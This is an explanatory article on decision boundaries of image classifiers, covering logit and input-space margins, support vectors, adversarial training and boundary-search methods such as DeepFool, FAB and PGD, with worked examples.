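# Finding inputs near a classifier's decision boundary and using them to move it

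## What is a decision boundary, and when is an input near it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as sorting photographs into cats, dogs and ships. Its predictions divide the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class, and the surfaces where those regions meet form its decision boundary. A small change to an input near the boundary can move it into a different class, and many of the classifier's mistakes are also near the boundary. Researchers therefore search for inputs there, generate more of them, and retrain the classifier to move the boundary. They still disagree about whether such inputs should get more weight in training, less weight or none. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because studies differ in what they count as near and even in which points they mean.

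### Scores, margins and distances

Most classifiers compute one number per class, called a score or logit, and predict the class with the highest. Write $z_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on input $x$, and $c$ for the correct class. The logit margin is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x)$$

An input's margin is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines the boundary of a class as the set of inputs where this margin is zero. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) instead subtracts the second-highest score from the highest, whichever class is correct. That version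 is never negative, so its sign doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

With more than two classes, the decision boundary is where the two highest scores tie. It consists of pieces, one for each pair of classes that meet. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines each piece as the set where the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ are equal. Such a tie matters only where no third class scores higher, since a tie for a lower place doesn't affect the prediction. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) excludes these lower ties by keeping only the points where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction between $i$ and $j$, then takes the union over all pairs.

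The input-space margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point of that boundary:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \text{ lies on the boundary}$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The Euclidean norm ($p = 2$) is straight-line distance. The maximum norm ($p = \infty$) is the largest change to any single coordinate.

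A small example shows how the two margins differ. A classifier with two classes needs only one score, the difference between their logits. Suppose this score is 3x + 4y − 10, where x and y are now the coordinates of a point in the plane, and the classifier predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The boundary is then the line 3x + 4y = 10. Point A = (2, 1.5), in the positive class, scores 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. Point B = (1, 1.2), in the negative class, scores 3 + 4.8 − 10 = −2.2. The classifier gets both right, with logit margins of 2 and 2.2.

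For a flat boundary, distance is the size of the score divided by the size of the weights. The weights here are 3 and 4, with Euclidean length √(9 + 16) = 5, so A lies 0.40 from the boundary and B lies 0.44 from it. Under the maximum norm, the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7, and the distances shrink to 0.29 and 0.31. A is therefore within 0.3 of the boundary in the maximum norm but not in the Euclidean norm. Subtracting 0.3 from each of A's coordinates gives (1.7, 1.2), which scores −0.1 and is across the boundary. A claim that an input is near the boundary should therefore state both a threshold and a norm.

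### Why a small logit margin need not mean a small distance

Multiplying the score in the example by ten changes neither the predictions nor the line, but A's score becomes 20 while its distance from the line stays 0.40. The ranking of points by score also stays the same, because every point's score grows by the same factor. But a nonlinear network can make its scores change quickly in one part of the input space and slowly in another.

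Suppose the classifier divides its score by 1 + x². That divisor is always positive, so no score changes sign and the boundary does not move. Point A now scores 2/5 = 0.40. The point (10, 0), which lies 4.0 from the boundary, used to score 20 and now scores 20/101, or about 0.20. Someone who picks near-boundary inputs by smallest logit margin would therefore choose (10, 0) before A, even though it is ten times as far from the boundary.

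The score leaves out the slope. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the distance to the boundary along a chosen direction as the gap between two logits divided by the difference between their slopes, plus error terms for how the scores bend along the way. In the original example, if A moves straight toward the line, the gap is 2, the slopes differ by 5, and the scores don't bend, so the distance is 0.40. In a network, the error terms can be large. Also, the rival class in the formula is the one whose score ties at the crossing, which may not be the runner-up at the starting point.

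In practice, how closely the logit margin tracks distance to the boundary varies between networks. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 image classifiers, all trained to withstand small perturbations, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They ranked the 10,000 test images by logit margin and by estimated distance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for thirty of the networks, and 0.43 and 0.28 for the other two. A value of 0.28 means that the two measures agree on which of two images is closer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

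So the logit margin is a fair substitute for distance in most of these networks and a bad one in a few. The strength of the correlation did not depend on how robust the network was. The network at 0.43 was trained with the method of Xu and colleagues, which works directly on input-space distance. They had warned that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance. These results don't cover ordinary networks with no training against perturbations, where nearly every input is so close to the boundary that ranking them may not mean much.

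The distances in such comparisons are estimates, because nobody can compute the exact distance for a deep network of realistic size. Researchers instead search for the nearest boundary point and measure the distance to the one they find. As *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) notes, this gives an upper bound on the true distance. A short measured distance is therefore solid evidence that an input is near the boundary, but a long one may only mean that the search missed a closer point.

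### Three kinds of "boundary sample"

The literature uses "boundary sample" and similar phrases for points that have little in common except their location, and sometimes not even that.

Some studies use "near the boundary" to mean correctly classified inputs whose predicted class would change if the input changed slightly. A and B qualify if the threshold is a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the boundary. Xu and colleagues call such inputs vulnerable, and in analyzing image classifiers they single out those less than 8/255 from the boundary in the maximum norm. The usual aim is to push the boundary further away from these inputs.

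Other studies include inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. If the point (1.5, 1.2) belongs to the positive class, its score of −0.7 is an error, but it is only 0.14 from the line. An error can also be far from the line. If the origin (0, 0) belongs to the positive class, its score of −10 is an error at a distance of 2.0. A method that sorts training data from the lowest logit margin upwards will put the origin first, ahead of every input near the boundary. Sorting by distance alone has a different weakness. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a vulnerable input can lie on either side of the boundary, so a score that detects vulnerability does not show whether the prediction is wrong.

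Boundary points are generated to lie on the boundary itself, within numerical tolerance. One line of work calls them flip points. In the example, (2, 1) is a boundary point because 6 + 4 − 10 = 0. It doesn't come from a dataset, so it has no label, and anyone who wants to retrain on it has to choose one.

Advice to "train on boundary samples" means something different in each case. For a correctly classified input, it means moving the boundary farther away. For a misclassified input, it means moving the boundary past the input, although the input's label may be wrong. For an input with no established answer, it means adding the input to the training set.

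### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Much of the modern interest in near-boundary inputs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change as measured by a chosen norm. A common choice for images is ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker change every value by up to 8, which people barely notice.

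Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to search for adversarial examples. It calculates how small changes in the input would affect the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. It then takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back within the budget if the step exceeded it, and repeats. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, PGD would move A across the line to (1.7, 1.2).

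Adversarial training is a defence that generates new adversarial examples against the current model at each stage of training and trains the model to give them their original labels. Paiton and colleagues say it is widely considered the best defence available.

Evaluations usually report both clean accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with no attack, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, one partly trained ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Because a weak attack makes any model look robust, researchers check claims of robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no tuning to the model. Under AutoAttack, a network that Xu and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 79.08% at a budget of 2/255, 53.20%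 at 8/255 and 16.12% at 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 85.65%.

An input counts towards robust accuracy if the model classifies it correctly and no boundary lies within ε, or at least none that the attack can find. The fall from 53.20% to 16.12% therefore means that about 37% of the test images are correctly classified and lie between 8/255 and 16/255 from the boundary, as far as AutoAttack can detect. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this link between robust accuracy and distance by calculating the percentage of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255. This percentage differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

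### Support vectors, and why deep networks lose the guarantee

The idea that the nearest points matter most is older than deep learning. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, described a two-class method, now known as the support vector machine, that places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes. Label the classes +1 and −1 and write the boundary as w·x + b = 0. Training looks for the shortest weight vector w for which every training point satisfies

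$$y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1$$

where $y_i$ is the label of point $x_i$. The empty strip between the classes is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the shortest w gives the widest strip. The points on the edges of the strip are the support vectors, and w is a weighted sum of them alone. Every other training point has a weight of zero.

Burges (1998) points out in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that retraining gives exactly the same boundary if all the other training points are deleted, or moved without entering the strip. A support vector machine trained on A and B alone would produce x + 0.3y = 1.905, which lies 0.52 from each of them, instead of 3x + 4y = 10. Adding a thousand points, each on the correct side and outside the strip, would not shift this boundary.

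Real data are rarely so tidy, so both papers allow errors but penalize them. In Burges's version, the support vectors then include the misclassified points. He compares each support vector to a force on a stiff sheet lying along the boundary, with a limit on how much force any one point can exert. By his equations, a misclassified point always exerts the maximum force, however large its error.

In other linear methods, the rule is a matter of degree. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability p, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows that each training point's contribution to certainty about the boundary contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor peaks at 0.25 on the boundary. It is about 0.105 for A, 0.090 for B, and 0.00005 for a point that scores 10. Distant points contribute less, but every point contributes something, and the textbook also advises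 keeping examples from across the whole range of the data.

Deep networks have a weaker guarantee than support vector machines. The support vector problem is convex, so a solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best overall. The nearest equivalent for networks is a theorem in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), which covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Under its assumptions, training moves towards weights that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of a maximum-margin problem. The same kind of conditions identify the solution of a support vector machine, but the network problem is in general not convex, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the conditions are then only local. *On Margin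 Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) described the question of when training reaches the true maximum as open. The theorem does not cover many practical networks, including the ResNets common in image classification, whose behaviour in this respect was not well understood according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022).

Even reaching the maximum margin might not keep inputs far from the boundary. These theorems measure the margin relative to the size of the network's weights. In a linear classifier this equals distance in input space, because the length of the weight vector is the slope of the score. In a network with even one hidden layer, the margin can be large while the distance is small. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that for certain datasets every two-layer network satisfying the KKT conditions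 is vulnerable to small perturbations, even when robust networks exist for the same data. The proof is restricted to datasets with fewer training examples than input dimensions, but in experiments the same perturbation also flipped almost all the labels in much larger datasets.

The idea of support vectors still partly applies inside a neural network. *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports simulations in which the last layer's boundary came very close to that of a linear support vector machine in the transformed space that the earlier layers produce. But the whole training set shapes those earlier layers, so removing the points far from the boundary and retraining may change the transformed space, and with it which points are nearest the boundary.

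It is unclear how many support vectors a deep network has. *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2018) extended the definition to networks with no training errors and found that about a tenth of the training examples qualified, but this count comes from a single simple task, separating the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. *Deep Support Vectors* (2024) argues that in high-dimensional data most points lie close to the boundary, so every training example would be a support vector. If this argument is right, picking out the inputs nearest the boundary would narrow the training set very little.

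## Where do trained networks place their boundaries?

In trained image classifiers, researchers have found the decision boundary very close to almost every image they measured, often in many directions. Ordinary training does not usually give a neural network the wide margin of a support vector machine.

### How the boundary moves during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far images lay from the boundary after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). They used MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (similar images of clothing), and averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen images. They estimated the distances with DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the predicted class changes.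 They claim the same findings for CIFAR-10, but they call the paper work in progress and leave those results to a later version.

Mickisch and colleagues found that images lay very close to the boundary in an untrained network. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. In a convolutional network (the standard design for images) trained on Fashion-MNIST for 40 epochs, the decline continued even when accuracy had nearly stopped changing. Test images were about as far from the boundary as training images. The paper shows these distances only as plotted curves, and the only size it describes in words is for MNIST, where the average Euclidean distance was nearly twice as high with adversarial training as with ordinary training.

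Adversarial training replaced half the images in each batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST the average distance to the boundary still fell, but later and by less, and on MNIST it rose slightly. The Euclidean distance stayed high even though the training attacks were bounded in maximum norm.

The same architectures behaved differently under adversarial training, which counts against explaining the decline by saying that the networks were too small to be accurate and also keep their boundaries far from the data. Overfitting is also a poor explanation, since the test error was falling during the same epochs. Mickisch and colleagues had no explanation, but a theorem in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) suggests one. If all the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, the trained network's output has a steep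 slope in directions perpendicular to that subspace, and the slope is steeper when the data occupy fewer dimensions. A small step in such a direction can then change the prediction, even though the training examples don't vary in that direction. This explanation is partial, because real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace and the theorem covers only two-layer networks.

Mouton and Theunissen (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that distance to the boundary does not in general predict how well a network performs on new data. It became a good predictor once they constrained the search for the boundary to account for where the data lie. Apparently, a network can keep its boundary far from images in the directions that matter for accuracy while placing it very close to them in other directions.

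Misclassified images were, on average, significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the misclassified images got closer as training went on, with or without adversarial examples. Mickisch and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which penalizes errors and so pulls the boundary towards the misclassified images. Most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the epoch before, which is consistent with a boundary slowly approaching the same images. When the boundary passes an image, that image becomes correctly classified but lies only just inside its class's region. These newly correct images lower the average distance of all correctly classified images, but not by enough to explain the whole decline.

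DeepFool stops at the first change of class, so the distance it gives for a misclassified image may be the distance to another wrong class. A short distance therefore doesn't guarantee that moving the boundary slightly would correct the error.

### Training for much longer

Mickisch and colleagues suggest that longer training might make a network less robust. They report that the decline persisted when they trained beyond 40 epochs, but they don't say how far beyond. Later studies disagree about whether longer training reduces robustness.

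The strongest evidence against the suggestion comes from Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk's *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024). They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, continued training long after it had fitted the data, and attacked it with PGD throughout. Robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and was almost equal to clean accuracy after 200,000. They call this delayed robustness and saw it in several other networks and datasets, using attack budgets from 0.03 (about 8/255) to 0.20. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) illustrates the effect in another network trained on MNIST.

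Humayun and colleagues explain this by the creases in the network's output, where its slope changes. A network built from the common ReLU units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function on each, so creases occur only where regions meet. They found that late in training the creases moved away from the images and gathered around the decision boundary, leaving the output smoother near the images.

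The effect may not apply to many networks in use, because it did not appear in networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales the signals between layers. Another reason for caution is that PGD needs usable gradients. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports that in networks trained far past their best test loss, the gradient was often too small to compute at points far from the boundary, and a one-step gradient attack became much less effective. Such a network can withstand a gradient attack even if its boundary has not moved. The problem arose mainly away from the training data, so it may not have affected the test images that Humayun and colleagues attacked. An attack that needs no gradients would help show whether the boundary moved.

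Other experiments support the findings of Mickisch and colleagues. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) found that training for more epochs made classifiers more vulnerable on Cora and CiteSeer, two datasets of scientific papers linked by citations. It recommends stopping where accuracy under attack peaks. Even adversarial training can go on too long. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), doubling the training time from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.64 percentage points. With additional data, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it by 1.43 points.

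Theory doesn't settle the conflict between these results. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that, under its assumptions, a smoothed version of the margin relative to the size of the weights never falls once the training loss is low enough. But that margin is not the same as distance in input space. Even when the boundary moves towards its best position, it may do so very slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for a tiny network whose boundary is a single point on a line, the point's distance from its best position shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t training steps. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

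### Closeness in many directions

The distance to the nearest boundary point describes only one direction. Anyone trying to repair a classifier also needs to know how many other directions lead to a boundary almost as close.

In an early count, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2017) found an average of about 44 mutually perpendicular directions per image in which a change of Euclidean length up to 5 fooled a simple network trained on MNIST. Paiton and colleagues later found a flaw in this count. The method clips pixel values to the permitted range after constructing the directions, which rotates them. In the 100 images they checked, no pair of clipped directions was still perpendicular.

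Their own method puts the pixel limits into the search. For each image x, it looks for a short change that makes the network misclassify the image, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, and is perpendicular to all the changes found so far. The m-th change is the solution of

$$\min_{\delta_m} \; \frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \lambda \|\delta_m\| \quad \text{such that } \delta_k \cdot \delta_m = 0 \text{ for all } k < m$$

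together with the conditions on misclassification and pixel values. L is the loss for the correct class, so the first term rewards a confident error, while λ sets the penalty on length and is itself tuned for each search. The search is greedy: it takes the closest boundary point it can find, fixes that direction, and moves on to the next, up to 50 per image.

The boundary could still be far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the first few changes and used binary search to locate the boundary along each one. They repeated this as the number of changes grew.

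They applied the method to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, all correctly classified. The networks were a ResNet and a larger WideResNet, each in an ordinary version and one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5. The paper lists accuracy at fixed Euclidean distances along each direction. Dividing by clean accuracy turns these figures into a count of how many of the 100 images had a boundary point within that distance:

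| Training | Distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of distance 0.25 spread evenly over them alters each value by about one level out of 255. In the ordinary network, a change this small crossed the boundary for 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. The distance to the boundary grew with each further direction, though more and more slowly. The changes needed to cross it were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but became noticeable at around the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

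The results for random directions were similar. The distance to the boundary rose smoothly as the number of dimensions increased, though in a minority of cases the boundary was much farther away in directions between those the search had found. The measured distances are probably too short, because Paiton and colleagues excluded crossings at impossible pixel values, which are more likely at longer distances. They kept crossings for at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

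The greedy distances, by contrast, may be too large, since a better search could find closer points. Point A from the earlier example is 0.40 from the line 3x + 4y = 10. A greedy search first picks the direction that runs straight to the line. The only perpendicular direction is parallel to the line and never reaches it, so the search would report one close direction. Yet two perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the shortest path, both reach the line at a distance of 0.57. Correcting this error could therefore only strengthen the finding that the boundary is close in many directions.

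With 100 images, a count such as 28 is uncertain by about 9 either way, but the difference between 100 and 28 at a distance of 0.5 is far too large to be chance. This result also differs from an earlier finding by Tramèr and colleagues, who compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. Along adversarial directions, the two networks' boundaries were 0.63 apart on average, compared with 0.32 for two ordinary networks, while the images were 1.64 from the boundary. They concluded that the adversarial training then in use left the boundary roughly where it was and mainly made the gradients that attackers rely on less useful. Paiton and colleagues' networks, by contrast, did have a boundary farther from the images, as far as they could tell from their search.

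It is less certain how widely the result holds. Paiton and colleagues repeated the work on 500 MNIST images and describe the trends as largely consistent, but judging by their figures, the effect looks weaker there. In the ordinary MNIST network, moving a distance of 2 reached the boundary for about 98% of images in the first direction but only about 5% in the tenth. At a distance of 4, the shares were 100% and about 67%. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, perhaps because the digits' pixels are already near the limits of the permitted range. Both datasets consist of very small images. All the images tested were correctly classified, so the experiments don't show what the boundary looks like around errors.

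### How curved the boundary is

Finding 50 directions suggests that the boundary bends around the image, although an imprecise search could account for some of them. If the boundary were flat, an image in a ten-class problem would have at most nine flat pieces around it, and an exact greedy search with no limits on pixel values would find at most one direction for each piece.

A boundary that curves around an image is close to it in more directions than a flat boundary at the same shortest distance. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.4 from the image and the boundary is an arc of radius 1, so that the arc's center is 0.6 from the image. A straight path at right angles to the shortest one reaches the arc after √(1² − 0.6²) = 0.8, twice the shortest distance, whereas it would never reach a flat boundary.

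The curvature of an arc is one divided by its radius, so a flat surface has a curvature of zero. For a boundary where two classes tie, let F be the difference between their scores. The curvature in a direction v along the surface is then, apart from its sign,

$$\frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|}$$

where v has length 1, H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, and ∇F is its gradient. In words, it is how fast the slope changes along the surface, divided by how steep F is. The directions in which a surface bends most and least, along with those in between, give its principal curvatures.

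Paiton and colleagues calculated these curvatures for 50 of their images, at boundary points along the first ten directions. They replaced the networks' ReLU units with smooth ones, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and has no useful second derivatives. They also tested the calculation on spheres, where the right answer is known. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, every curvature should be 0.1. Their formula was correct to within rounding error, while two formulas from earlier work were off by 0.01 and by about 150,000. They acknowledge that the earlier formulas may have worked for the cases they were used for, but older curvature figures should be treated with caution.

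At every boundary point, the surface bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved in the directions found by the search than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary test images. The type of training mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy on test images.

Other studies support the connection between flatness and robustness. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimated boundary curvature from a network's predictions alone and found a connection on both CIFAR-10's tiny images and ImageNet's much larger photographs. Flatness also seems to contribute to robustness. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that defences that penalize curvature directly during otherwise ordinary training achieve robustness comparable to that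 of adversarial training.

### What this means for repair

Pushing a linear classifier's boundary straight back from its nearest point moves it back everywhere, but a curved boundary can move back in one place without moving in another. If a repair moved the ordinary CIFAR-10 boundary only in the first direction, 95 of the 100 images would still have a boundary point within 0.25 in the second direction. This is the main argument for generating a set of boundary points around an input and retraining on all of them.

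Such a set may also need to cover several rival classes. Paiton and colleagues recorded which classes lay across the boundary in the 50 directions around each image, and usually found more than one. In the ResNet, adversarial training made the mix of these classes more even for images from eight of the ten classes. A repair aimed at one pair of classes could leave an image close to its boundary with the others.

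But they measured finished networks and did not retrain on a single point to see what happened in the remaining directions. All parts of the boundary depend on the same weights, so correcting one point can shift the boundary elsewhere, for better or worse. Results from adversarial training suggest that the points need not all be generated at once. PGD typically supplies one adversarial example per image at a time, yet only 4 images had a boundary point within 0.5 in the tenth direction in the adversarially trained network, compared with 100 in the ordinary one. This is probably because each new attack runs against the current model, so once training has moved the boundary away in one direction, the next attack finds another. However, 28 images still had a boundary point within the training budget in the first direction, and adversarial training reduced clean accuracy to 90.83%, compared with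 95.25% for the ordinary network.

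## How are near-boundary inputs found?

The methods that find near-boundary inputs with the least computation rank existing inputs by scores the classifier already computes, while those that need the most solve an optimization problem for each input. A search can fail by returning a point that is not on the boundary or by missing a closer boundary point. Researchers who call a boundary point exact usually mean only that it lies on the boundary, so a closer one may exist.

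### Ranking inputs by score

The quickest method is to run every input through the classifier once and pick those with the smallest logit margins. It needs no gradients and takes the same amount of computation per input as an ordinary prediction.

Ngnawé and colleagues explain why this can work. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. In the space of features, the boundary between the predicted class $i$ and another class $j$ is therefore flat, and the Euclidean distance to it is

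$$\frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2}$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two classes' weights. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, the smallest of these distances is the logit margin divided by a constant. The ranking then carries over to the input space only if the earlier layers keep inputs in the same order of distance. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a cut-off on the logit margin can separate vulnerable inputs from robust ones perfectly, at every perturbation budget, only when the two margins rank all inputs identically. In the two networks where the rankings agreed poorly, a cut-off strict enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged a very large share of the robust ones.

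Many practitioners rank by confidence instead. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so it gives the same ranking as the logit margin. In the earlier example, confidence is 88% for point A and 90% for point B. Confidence also compresses differences between large gaps, since any gap above 10 gives a confidence above 99.99%.

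In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) compared networks' confidence with the inputs' distance to the decision boundary. They gave their networks 100 wavelet coefficients per MNIST image, which summarize its patterns at several scales, and measured distance in those coefficients. Most misclassified digits were close to the boundary, yet more than 73% of them had a confidence of at least 80%. One network labelled an "8" as a "3" with 98% confidence, although the image was only 0.16 from the boundary with "8" and 0.56 from the boundary with the next closest class.

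They found the same pattern in a classifier of breast tumours. Every misclassified test case had a confidence of at least 97.4%, but the errors were closer to the boundary, at an average distance of 0.022, compared with 0.103 for correct classifications. The classifier made only about six errors on the test set, so the MNIST result is stronger evidence. In both cases, searching for near-boundary inputs by low confidence would have missed most of the errors. These classifiers were ordinary networks, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand perturbations.

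### Dividing the margin by its slope

A better estimate takes into account how quickly the scores change. If the scores were linear, the distance to the boundary would be

$$\hat d(x) = \min_{k \neq i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla z_i(x) - \nabla z_k(x)\|_q}$$

where $i$ is the predicted class and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. For Euclidean distance, $q$ is 2. For the maximum norm, $q$ is 1, which means adding up the absolute values of the coordinates. This first-order estimate requires a gradient for each class in addition to the forward pass.

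The same calculation gives the boundary point itself. For a two-class linear score, it subtracts the gradient multiplied by the score and divided by the gradient's squared length. In the example with the boundary 3x + 4y = 10, the gradient is (3, 4) and its squared length is 25:

- A scores 2, so its nearest boundary point is (2, 1.5) − (2/25)(3, 4) = (1.76, 1.18).
- B scores −2.2, so its nearest boundary point is (1, 1.2) + (2.2/25)(3, 4) = (1.264, 1.552).

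These answers are exact because the score is linear.

The estimate also helps when the score is not linear. Dividing the example's score by 1 + x² left the boundary in place but gave the distant point (10, 0) a smaller logit margin than A. The first-order estimates for the divided score are 0.47 for A and 4.9 for (10, 0), which is the correct order. Both estimates exceed the true distances of 0.40 and 4.0 because the slope at the starting point differs from the slope on the way to the boundary.

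### Why a curved boundary needs repeated steps

If the score or the boundary curves, a single linear step usually stops short of the boundary or goes past it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, therefore repeat the step:

1. Compute the scores and their gradients at the current point.
2. Treat the scores as linear, and find the other class whose boundary is closest.
3. Move to that estimated boundary.
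4. Repeat until the predicted class changes, then lengthen the total change by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

Suppose a two-class classifier has the score x² − y, so its boundary is the parabola y = x². At the point (2, 0.5), the score is 3.5 and the gradient is (4, −1), which has length 4.12. Dividing the score by this length gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, 0.85. A step of that length against the gradient leads to (1.18, 0.71), where the score is still 0.68. Repeating the procedure leads to (0.93, 0.81), with a score of 0.06, and then to (0.91, 0.82), with a score of less than 0.001.

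The third point is practically on the parabola, 1.14 from the start. The nearest boundary point, (1, 1), is 1.118 from the start. The single step underestimated this distance by about a quarter, while three steps came within 2% of it.

The remaining error arises because the path bends. Each step takes the shortest route from the latest point, which need not be the shortest route from the original input. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) identifies this as DeepFool's main problem. Its own attack, FAB, finds the point on the linearized boundary nearest the current point and the one nearest the original input, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB to measure the distances in their comparison.

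*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses the fact that the shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. When DeepFool reaches the boundary, SuperDeepFool computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of the total change that runs along that gradient. DeepFool then continues from the corrected point. In the parabola example, one correction and one more step lead to (1.02, 1.04), which is 1.119 from the start.

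On CIFAR-10, DeepFool found changes with a median Euclidean length of 0.15, using 14 gradient calculations. Adding the correction after each crossing reduced the median to 0.10 but required 32 gradient calculations. DeepFool's typical distance was therefore at least 50% too long. Part of the excess comes from overshooting. In a test on 1,000 images, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues could shrink most of DeepFool's changes by about 10% before the changes stopped fooling the network. A 10% cut would only bring 0.15 down to 0.135, so most of the gap is probably due to the direction of DeepFool's changes.

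DeepFool is fast. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that it usually needed fewer than three steps. For one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, while an earlier optimization method took over 50 seconds to find changes of almost the same size. A one-step attack took only 0.18 seconds, but its changes were about five times as large. That size comparison is biased in DeepFool's favour, because the one-step attack changed every image by the same amount, set high enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

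Neither version is guaranteed to find the closest boundary point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool reaches the boundary of a two-class classifier if the input starts close enough and the gradient is not too small and doesn't change too quickly, but they don't prove that it takes the shortest path.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a variant of DeepFool that stops when the prediction differs from the correct label. If an input is already misclassified, this variant stops immediately without estimating its distance to the boundary, so someone searching for errors near the boundary needs the original version.

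### Attacking with a small budget

A different approach is to fix a perturbation budget, attack every input, and record which predictions change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

where L is the loss and y is the label. It changes every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD costs one gradient for each of its steps.

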